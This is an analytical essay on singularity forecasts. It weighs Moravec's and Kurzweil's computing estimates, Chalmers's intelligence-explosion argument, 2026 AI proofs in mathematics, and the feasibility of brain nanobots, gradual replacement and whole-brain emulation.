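The 1,000-dollar threshold is an economic idea. Moravec reasoned that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to produce one artificial human when "inexpensive original-model humans" were available by the million, so AI research would have to wait until computing was cheap. He expected manufacturers to train a program once on a big factory computer and copy it into many robots, each with its own modest processor. AI companies now use very expensive machines to run the finished programs as well as train them, which is worth the expense because millions of customers share the machines. The AI chips that companies bought in the last quarter of 2025 can perform about 5×10²¹ 16-bit operations per second at their peak. That equals more than 50 million brains by Moravec's estimate, about 260,000 by Kurzweil's, and fewer than 400 by the detailed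 emulation model.

Large clusters also have enough computing power for brain emulation, at least on paper. Zanichelli and colleagues note that xAI's Colossus cluster, with 100,000 H100s, has a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ operations per second, above the requirement of their detailed model. They cite a group that has already run a human-scale simulation on 14,000 processors. Such simulations lack biological data, since nobody has mapped the wiring of a human brain.

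People disagreed from the start about whether hardware determines how fast AI advances. Moravec argued that machine vision, speech recognition and chess had improved in step with the speed of researchers' computers. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the *Peer Commentary* that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they needed so much computing. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought the obstacle was how much knowledge the program had, and a faster computer might not help with those. Moravec maintained that computing power was the main constraint "under current circumstances", but accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly had a great deal of it. He wondered whether "Microsoft or someone else" might one day try this.

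Both men were partly right. Modern AI systems get their knowledge through training, which uses large amounts of computing, so Hanson's bottleneck partly turned into Moravec's. But training takes far more computing than running the finished program. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition network used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ to learn how. Comparing a brain with a 1,000-dollar computer therefore leaves out the computing needed to produce a mind and covers only what is needed to run it.

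Better algorithms reduce both costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Hardware that improves by 49 percent a year can account for only about a fifth of that fall on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from better algorithms and from economic forces such as competition between suppliers. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year.

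The brain estimates therefore matter much less for AI than Kurzweil and Moravec supposed. AI developers can look for ways to do what a brain does with less computation, and they can share one expensive machine among many users, so they don't need to wait until 1,000 dollars buys any particular number of operations. An emulation has less room for shortcuts, because it must reproduce whatever details of the brain turn out to matter. If the detailed model is about right, a personal computer that can run an emulation is decades away at the current pace.

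## Would machine minds go far beyond human ability?

A computer with a brain's processing power still needs a program that puts the power to use, and cheaper chips don't determine how capable that program can become. The main reason for expecting machine minds to go far beyond the human level is Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a better one. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke this reasoning into premises that people can dispute one at a time:

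1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. If there is AI at that level, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.

Chalmers defined superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. But his timescales were loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades. Each premise of his argument also assumed that nothing would get in the way, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention. He thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to build the next generation.

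The premise about human-level AI assumes that the brain is a machine whose abilities engineers can reproduce. One argument for the premise is that engineers could, in principle, emulate a brain. Another is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. A critic can reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too long and complex for anyone to repeat. Chalmers judges intelligence only by behaviour in this argument, so it does not depend on whether the machines are conscious.

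Going beyond the human level requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Brain emulation doesn't obviously qualify, because once an emulation behaves like the original brain, copying the brain more accurately doesn't make the emulation more intelligent. Emulated researchers could still help find an extendible method, particularly if they ran fast or in large numbers.

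The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, a hundred generations multiply intelligence by about 14,000. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. It also needs a sensible scale, because Chalmers admits that a sequence that explodes on one scale may not explode on another, such as a logarithmic one.

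### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

A machine mind could surpass people by thinking the same thoughts faster, by working alongside many others, or by having better thoughts. Chalmers does not count speed alone as intelligence. He treats a "speed explosion", in which fast machines design still faster processors, as logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion. He credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with an early discussion, in 1985, of both the speed explosion and a "population explosion" of artificial researchers.

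In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a virtual society that speeds up uniformly. Its members wouldn't notice, because their clocks and their neighbours would speed up with them. People outside could follow recordings in slow motion for a while, but would eventually lose track. So a society could run a million times faster without any of its members becoming cleverer.

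Kurzweil conflates the three kinds in his illustration of the thousand enhanced scientists. They eventually become a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, and he concludes that they would then make a century of progress in an hour. But a million hours is 114 years, so speed alone accounts for the century and the extra intelligence adds nothing to the calculation.

His claim that nonbiological intelligence will be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful" has a similar problem. A trillion trillion is 10²⁴. By his formula for price-performance, $1,000 would buy 10²⁴ times the processing power of all human brains by about 2090, so the phrase fits his hardware projection. It is best read as a claim about calculations per second, which someone could use to run more minds, faster minds or larger ones.

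A millionfold increase in computation can add little to what a program can do. Suppose a program solves puzzles by trying every possible sequence of steps, with ten choices at each step. If it can try 10⁸ sequences, it can search eight steps ahead. On a computer a million times faster, it can try 10¹⁴ sequences and search 14 steps ahead. A better program that could rule out seven hopeless choices at each step without extra computation would have only three to try, and could search 16 steps ahead on the original computer.

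The value of extra speed depends on the problem. A computer that is a million times faster can check a list a million times as long in the same time. In a game, it might look only six steps further ahead, but that may be enough to turn a player who always loses into one who always wins. So nobody can convert Kurzweil's number into a degree of ability without specifying which problems the machines are working on and how good their methods are.

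### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves allowed that a singularity might happen one day, but argued that nobody could write the software for it without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. In their view, that understanding doesn't grow exponentially. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, which slows them down. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They also thought major breakthroughs come at irregular intervals and sometimes force scientists to reopen questions they had considered settled.

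AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* distinguishes three routes to the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected the complexity brake to slow all three, but AI Impacts points out that they don't measure how fast any of these fields is moving or how far it has to go. Slow progress towards a distant goal could still reach it by 2045.

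Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports an estimate by the neuroscientist Christof Koch of how long it would take to work out all the interactions among the 2 million neurons of a visual cortex. He put it at about 10 million years, even with computers improving according to Moore's law. The number of possible interactions rises so steeply with the number of parts that faster computers hardly help.

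In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that his critics had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He gave a fuller answer in a later book, which the science writer Matt Ridley found persuasive. The brain grows from a fairly small amount of information, about 25 million bytes of the genome by Kurzweil's count, and it is highly repetitive. Certain basic pattern-recognising circuits occur perhaps 300 million times.

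The repetition is a good answer to Koch's calculation, because a scientist who understands one circuit doesn't have to start over with the next. The argument from the genome is weaker. The rules of chess fit on a page, but people studied the game for centuries without exhausting it. A genome also needs a growing body and years of learning to produce an intelligent adult.

Today's AI systems get most of their abilities from training on large amounts of data, and their developers never had the detailed theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves considered necessary. The mathematical results of 2026, described below, are strong evidence that at least some abilities at the highest human level don't require such a theory. The lack of one may still slow brain emulation, which depends on knowing what the parts of a brain do. AI progress could also slow for a different reason, if each improvement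 to a system is harder to find than the one before.

### When does improvement feed on itself?

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural objection to an intelligence explosion. In his example, a 10 percent increase in intelligence in one generation leads to a 5 percent increase in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. However many generations follow, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level.

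He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. He compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. But Turing worked when the field was new. The comparison shows that ability matters a great deal at a given moment, though not whether greater ability can sustain the rate of progress as the easy discoveries run out.

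A simple model makes the disagreement more exact. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it does on a fixed computer, and let R be the amount of research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below one because different teams often try the same idea. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If a fixed number of people do the research, R stays the same and growth slows as A rises.

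If AI does the research, R rises along with A, because better software does more research on the same computers. Replacing R with A gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement more than offsets the extra difficulty of the next, and growth accelerates. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth fades. The table shows the difference when the first doubling takes one year.

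| λ − β | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 71 percent | 3.3 years |
| 0 | The same | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 141 percent | 75 years |

Even when growth fades in this model, it has no ceiling, unlike in Chalmers's sequence. In the last row, the software still eventually becomes a thousand times better, although that takes a lifetime. So somebody can reject the explosion and still expect machines to go far beyond people. Taken literally, the top row reaches infinity after about 3.4 years, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth before then.

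Past research gives some idea of the exponents. When software has improved at a steady rate for some time, the ratio of λ to β is roughly the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. As mentioned earlier, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If research effort also grew sixfold a year, the returns were exactly at the threshold. If effort only doubled each year, every doubling of effort produced about 2.6 doublings of efficiency, well above the threshold.

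Effort is hard to define, because AI researchers need computers for their experiments as well as ideas. If most of the past growth in effort was growth in computing, then adding millions of artificial researchers to a fixed number of chips would help much less than the model implies, because they would have more ideas than they could test.

### Waiting for laboratories and factories

The same problem is worse in fields that rely on physical experiments. Allen and Greaves stressed how much of science is slow laboratory work. Suppose researchers on a ten-year project spend six years thinking and four waiting for results. If they thought a million times faster, the project would still take a little over four years, so it would go only about two and a half times as fast.

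In 1996 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made an argument for a speed explosion that both Chalmers and Hutter quote. He assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work. Once computers do the design, the first doubling would take two years. The designers would then be twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, then six months, then three, and the speed would become infinite after four years.

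This calculation counts only the time spent on design. Suppose that building each generation of chips takes another year, however clever the designers are. The doublings then take 3 years, 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, and ten of them take about 14 years instead of just under four. Growth would still be very fast, but it would settle into an ordinary exponential, approaching one doubling a year.

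In Hutter's description, the software minds would design better manufacturing machines as well as better computers, and those machines would build still better ones, so the year in the factory would shrink too. This is plausible up to a point. A better designer can remove wasted time from a production line or learn more from each experiment, but some delays come from physical processes, such as the growth of a crystal or a cell culture.

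Software is the more serious exception, because a new algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as someone finds it. Chalmers adds that even if returns to intelligence diminish, a modest gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. The bottlenecks therefore limit some kinds of progress much more than others. They should matter least in fields such as mathematics, where researchers generally need no laboratory and can check an answer quickly.

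### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta explains that such a force may represent gravity or a propeller, and that the prize version of the problem requires the force to be smooth.

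Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI fully formulated the result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If all the agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The proof is therefore excellent evidence of what many fast minds can do together, but it is harder to tell from it whether any single agent thought better than a good mathematician.

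The origin of the method matters for the same reason. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made on the problem. They had built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster said that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, people supplied more of the central idea than one would infer from the figures alone. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result.

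An attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence about the quality of AI thinking. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function, whose positions determine how prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to prove the hypothesis, and it failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did make progress on a related problem, raising the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent.

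On 20 November, Alpöge released a complete proof, which he and Claude had found in about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches and Claude developed the mathematical arguments, with Claude's share of the work growing as they went on. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's technique fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

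The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Specialists confirmed a day later that the theorem in the files is the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof uses no extra assumptions, and that several independently written checking programs accept it. So the result is secure even though no human yet fully understands the proof, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

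This makes it difficult to say how much of the achievement was insight and how much was stamina. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, compares the proof with OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. When experts examined the October proof, they found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine. The November proof looked completely different to Keating at first glance. If that impression holds up, Claude and Alpöge contributed new ideas as well as an enormous amount of careful work.

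In mathematics, then, machines have at least reached the level of the best people. The proof supports the premise that AI can go beyond that level, though a gifted mathematician chose the direction. The change between August and November also suggests an extendible method. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had not set up a controlled comparison and Alpöge's guidance may explain part of the difference.

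However, Chalmers's premises concern intelligence in general, and proving theorems is only one ability. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. Chalmers anticipated this objection. His argument doesn't require general intelligence if some capacity, such as programming ability, improves itself and other abilities improve with it. He left open how closely such abilities are linked, and these proofs don't settle the question.

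### Can AI speed up AI research?

An AI with uneven abilities could still start the process Good described. Chalmers notes that the first system only has to be able to design a better one, even if it does not match people overall. Skill at AI research is therefore the ability that matters most.

Yudkowsky thinks that skill is now within reach. In remarks quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but shows that the production line works.

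The strength of his argument depends on how much AI research resembles proving theorems. Some of it is close. A programmer who makes a training program run faster can measure the gain within minutes, and a model can try thousands of variations. Other parts are much less like mathematics. Testing whether a new training method produces a more capable model may require training a large one, which takes weeks and many chips, and even then a good test score may not carry over to real work. There is no check for a research strategy comparable to Lean, which rejects every false proof, however convincing, unless the checker itself has a bug.

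Understanding AI describes whether current models can already accelerate AI progress as a crucial question. It notes that the Riemann proof seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable, but concludes that "nobody knows for sure". The premise that improvement will repeat therefore has much less support than the other two.

Better evidence would come from the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms began to improve much faster than sixfold a year, while the number of researchers and the computing available for experiments stayed about the same, AI would be the likely cause. A single jump in the rate would not show an explosion, because automating a task can speed up research once without making it keep accelerating. In the model above, returns are over the threshold only if the rate keeps rising as the AI gets better.

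## Could living people become nonbiological?

Kurzweil expects living people to join the nonbiological civilisation, and writers have proposed three main ways they could. Kurzweil would use nanobots to connect the living brain to outside computers. Moravec would replace the brain with electronics one part at a time. Others hope to preserve a brain at death, scan it and run a copy on a computer. The nanobots would leave the brain intact, but nobody knows how to build them. Scanning relies mostly on microscopes that already exist, but it destroys the brain.

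### Nanobots in the capillaries

Red blood cells, which are about 7 micrometres across, squeeze through the brain's capillaries in single file. A nanobot should be much smaller, perhaps 1 micrometre wide, to avoid blocking these vessels. Few neurons lie more than about 20 micrometres from a capillary, so a sensor on the capillary wall might detect the electrical pulse when a nearby neuron fires. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil pointed to a "neuron transistor" from the Max Planck Institute that could detect a neuron's firing, or trigger it, without piercing the cell.

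A nanobot beside one neuron would detect when it fired and signal a second nanobot to make another neuron fire. The two nanobots would act as an extra connection between the neurons. Other nanobots would pass signals to and from a computer outside the skull, so part of the circuit could run on the computer. As that part grew, it would do more of the person's thinking, until the biological part contributed very little, even though no neurons had to be removed.

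No such nanobots exist, so the only way to test the idea is to calculate what they would need. One nanobot for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would add up to less than a tenth of a millilitre, so there is room for them. Heat is a more serious constraint. If the nanobots together can add a tenth to the 20 watts of heat the brain already produces, each one could use about 23 picowatts (trillionths of a watt).

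The blood could perhaps supply that much power. Tad Hogg and Robert Freitas, two advocates of medical nanorobots, calculated in *Chemical Power for Microscopic Robots in Capillaries* (2010) that a robot of this size could get up to several tens of picowatts from glucose and oxygen if it used all the oxygen that reached its surface. Real fuel cells produce far less. One that MIT engineers built in 2012 produced 3.4 microwatts per square centimetre in steady operation, or 0.2 picowatts for a cube 1 micrometre wide.

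Even 23 picowatts would power only about 33 arithmetic operations per second at the energy efficiency of an Nvidia H100, so nearly all the computing would have to happen elsewhere. Making neurons fire takes much more energy. A conventional electrode uses very roughly a billionth of a joule per pulse, so each nanobot could deliver only one pulse every 43 seconds, far too slow to keep up with a neuron in the cortex. A nanobot very close to its target might need less energy, but the capillary wall separates them.

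Virtual reality would be easier, because it needs access to only a few million sensory nerve fibres. Ten million nanobots, each delivering ten pulses a second, would together produce a tenth of a watt of heat, which is probably tolerable. Each nanobot would need hundreds of times more power than Hogg and Freitas expect the blood to provide, so the power would have to come from outside the body.

Communication between nanobots is also difficult, because an antenna works poorly if it is much shorter than the wavelength it transmits. An antenna 1 micrometre long would suit infrared light, but brain tissue scatters infrared. Hogg and Freitas proposed ultrasound instead, and calculated that nanobots about 100 micrometres apart could exchange 10,000 bits per second.

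That is enough for two neighbouring nanobots, but signals also have to leave the head. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, calculates that recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion data points per second. A signal from deep in the brain would need several hundred hops of 100 micrometres to reach the skull, and the nanobots near the surface would have to relay the other nanobots' signals too. In *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (2019), Nuno Martins, Freitas and colleagues therefore add optical fibres with a total volume of 30 cubic centimetres. This might solve the problem in theory, but the fibres would make the implant much larger than a dose of particles in the blood.

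Each nanobot also has to find its place among roughly 600 kilometres of capillaries and stay there. Collisions with water molecules would move it by roughly its own width every second and spin it, so it could not simply hold a course. Swimming takes little energy at this scale, and white blood cells can cling to vessel walls, so neither movement nor anchoring looks impossible. But white blood cells find their way by following chemical signals from the tissue, and no known signal marks the position of a particular neuron.

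The body would also try to remove the nanobots. The liver and spleen clear many foreign particles from the blood within minutes, and particles that escape can cause clots. If one in a million of 86 billion nanobots failed each day, 86,000 failed nanobots would be left in the brain daily. Blood can flow around small blockages in the capillaries, but the damage could accumulate over the decades that Kurzweil expects people to use the nanobots.

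### Can anyone build such machines?

In *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture* (2008), the physicist Richard Jones argues that the usual picture of nanobots relies on the wrong kind of engineering, with gears, bearings and motors shrunk to a few billionths of a metre. At that size, heat constantly shakes the parts, they stick to one another, and water acts like a very thick liquid. In the body, proteins also quickly coat foreign surfaces. Living cells contain working nanoscale machines, but these are soft molecules that change shape as water molecules hit them. Jones therefore expects successful nanotechnology to resemble biology more than tiny robots.

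Advocates reply that they have already allowed for heat and stickiness. Eric Drexler, who did most to popularise molecular machines, calculated in *Nanosystems* (1992) that parts made of diamond-like material could be stiff enough to work despite thermal vibration. He proposed sealing the machinery in a vacuum, away from water and stray molecules. This is a reasonable answer for the inside of a nanobot, but it helps less with the outside, which has to take in fuel, grip the capillary wall and sense neurons while in contact with blood. Jones also asks how anyone would get from present chemistry to the first diamond-like machine, and no laboratory has yet built one.

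Engineers have built devices with some of the abilities that nanobots would need. In 2025 a group at MIT led by Deblina Sarkar attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices through the bloodstream to an inflamed part of the brain, where near-infrared light from outside the body powered them, allowing them to stimulate neurons. This delivery method is close to Kurzweil's, but the devices can't target a particular neuron, record its activity or send data out.

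Other groups have built devices that compute or transmit, but they are much too large for a capillary. Researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan built swimming robots in 2025 that carry a computer, sensors and solar cells. Each measures 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, about 3 million times the volume of a nanobot 1 micrometre wide. A Cornell implant about 300 micrometres long recorded brain activity in mice for a year and transmitted the data by light, but surgeons had to place it in the brain. Subsense's nanoparticles avoid surgery, but a cap outside the head controls them. To build what Kurzweil describes, engineers would have to combine all these abilities in one device and make billions of copies. That looks very unlikely by the early 2030s.

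### Replacing the brain part by part

Moravec described the replacement route in *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake, measures a thin layer of neurons and writes a program that behaves as they do. When the patient presses a button, electrodes let the program temporarily take over from the layer. The surgeon adjusts the program until the patient notices no difference, then removes the layer and starts on the one below. Eventually the skull is empty, and the surgeon connects the program to a new artificial body.

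To finish in ten years, the robot would have to replace about 270 neurons every second, and to finish in a day, a million per second. Each neuron receives about 2,000 connections on average, and a replacement must send the right signals to the living cells that remain. The patient's button is also a poor test, because a new layer could feel exactly right for a minute and still fail to store memories a week later.

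Doctors have taken only small steps in this direction. In 2018 a team led by Robert Hampson used electrodes to play patients' own patterns of brain activity back into the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, and improved their performance on memory tests by about a third. The device helped living tissue but did not replace it.

Replacement requires the same knowledge of neurons as brain emulation, and the surgeon must also apply it in a living patient without interruption, so replacement seems unlikely to come before emulation. Its main attraction is philosophical, because there is never a moment when the patient dies and a copy starts up.

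### From a preserved brain to a computer model

Scanning a whole brain in enough detail means cutting it up or chemically treating it, so the process starts with preservation. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* explains that the brain's small vessels progressively deteriorate once blood stops flowing, which makes it harder to pump preservatives through them. According to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026), the start-up Nectome found that the fine structure of pig brains survived well when the procedure began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, but that cells had clearly broken down when it began after about 18 minutes.

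Future Timeline (2026) reports that researchers could trace the neurons' fibres through the well-preserved samples, and that such brains might keep at about −35 °C. Nectome plans to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon, which allows physician-assisted death, so that its staff can begin preserving the brain as soon as doctors confirm death, since delay makes a large difference to the result. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a case in which pathologists removed a woman's brain 20 hours after death and soaked it in preservative. They could still see synapses, but the surrounding tissue was full of holes.

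A preserved brain that looks intact under a microscope may still lack something the person needs. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists in *What Are Memories Made Of?* (2025). About 70 percent agreed that lasting memories depend mainly on the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. But the respondents' median estimate of the chance of creating a successful emulation from a preserved brain was about 40 percent.

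The next step is to image the tissue with electron microscopes, which can show individual synapses in slices tens of nanometres thick. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forum memo, estimates that imaging a human brain would take 190,000 of these microscopes one year and cost around 100 billion dollars. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, uses a gel to swell the tissue about twentyfold so that ordinary light microscopes can show the details. If its developers can combine it with faster optics, the memo estimates that the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years and 4 billion dollars.

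Software then has to follow each neuron from slice to slice, and people have to correct its mistakes. This has worked for the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a complete wiring map, or connectome, of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives its size as 166,700 neurons and the checking time alone as 44 person-years. Yet only 40 percent of the connections have a checked neuron at both ends.

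Researchers have mapped far less of any mammal's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes the largest human sample as a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007 percent of the brain. Researchers have fully checked 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons. The largest detailed mouse sample is also a cubic millimetre, or about 0.2 percent of a mouse's brain.

The cost of mapping a whole mouse brain has become very uncertain because AI is taking over the checking. Schons recounts a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust that put imaging at 200 to 300 million dollars, human checking at 7 to 21 billion, and the whole project at up to 17 years. A person may need 40 hours to check one mouse neuron. Google's PATHFINDER software, trained on thousands of examples to recognise real neurons, cuts that work about 80-fold. Schons now thinks a mouse map could take five years and cost 100 million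 dollars, though elsewhere in the essay he says the low hundreds of millions. The McGovern Institute reports a slower estimate of 10 to 15 years. Simply scaling the 100 million dollar figure up to a human brain gives about 100 billion dollars for the first map.

### What the wiring leaves out

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to its inputs. Electron microscopes reveal very little of the chemistry that determines those responses. Modellers would like to record every neuron in a living brain and adjust their equations until the model behaves the same way, but nobody has done that for any animal. The best recordings cover about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and last only a few minutes.

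Physical limits make whole-brain recordings of mammals much less likely. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to study small animals first, learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and apply the results to larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative, but it is essential to the scanning route because nobody can record from a dead brain.

The human-scale simulation on 14,000 processors, mentioned earlier, lacked most of this data. Researchers at Fudan University ran it in 2024 at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each of the 86 billion neurons an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. With wiring this approximate, the simulation could not have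 contained anyone's memories.

Zanichelli and colleagues would call this a simulation rather than an emulation, because it doesn't reproduce the brain's internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory or find that it was missing. The digital likenesses that Kurzweil expects by the end of the 2020s would be simulations in this sense, however convincing they are to friends and relatives.

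### The Eon Systems fly

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. Its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that the team joined an existing model of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body.

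The program runs in a loop. When a virtual leg touches sugar, for example, the program activates the brain model's taste neurons. The brain model, which has about 140,000 simplified neurons, then runs for 15 milliseconds. Next, the program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Their activity makes the body turn, walk, clean itself or eat, and the body's movements change what it senses in the next 15 milliseconds.

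The brain model does less than a viewer would assume. It signals "walk forward", but a separate controller, which engineers trained to imitate real flies, moves the six legs. A living fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord for this, and Eon simulated none of them. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The video also shows activity in the visual system, but Eon admits this is "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on the simulated fly's behaviour. The simulation largely omits hormones, hunger and learning.

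The most damaging criticism, made in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, is that three rules (clean when dusty, eat when there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the entire brain model and produce nearly the same video. So the video can't show whether the wiring map contributes anything useful. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

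At the University of Washington, Bing Wen Brunton's team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body, then made the fly walk by training a network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that a random network might work as well in Eon's fly. The comparison is not exact, because Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body, while Eon says it chose its links by hand. Still, Brunton's experiment shows that lifelike walking is poor evidence of a lifelike brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that Eon's fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it an "embodied model".

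The brain model itself provides better evidence. Shiu and colleagues published it in 2024, before Eon gave it a body, and used it to predict which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar. Experiments on real flies broadly confirmed the predictions, so the wiring clearly carries a lot of information about simple reflexes. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, argues that a proper test must look for known biological patterns inside the model as well as at its behaviour.

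### Why a wiring map cannot learn

A real brain changes as it works. A burst of signals may strengthen or weaken a synapse for less than a second. Other changes in strength develop over minutes or hours and can last much longer. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. These changes are called plasticity. A wiring map records their results at one moment but not the rules that produced them.

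Most current models, like the detailed one described earlier, leave out the lasting changes. Such a model might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it couldn't remember a conversation the next day.

The rules are hard to discover because the microscopes that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue, so scientists can't photograph the same synapse twice. The forum memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and examining different cells at different times. It estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and that 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are necessary. Once scientists had the rules, they could probably reuse most of them for other brains.

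Small errors in the rules could matter a lot. Antidepressants, sleep loss and small genetic differences all affect how people learn or feel, while the wiring stays mostly the same. The memo concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might think coherently but drift away from the original personality, as if it were permanently on a drug. In his writing on uploading, Jones goes further and argues that the brain's basic unit of computation is the molecule, not the neuron, in which case even a perfect wiring map would leave out most of what matters.

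The worm is a reason for caution, because scientists have had its wiring map since 1986 and still don't have a faithful emulation. Schons replies that the worm is hard to study because its head swings too quickly for microscopes to follow individual neurons. That explains some of the delay, but it also means that a complete map was not enough to emulate even 300 neurons.

### A human emulation by 2045?

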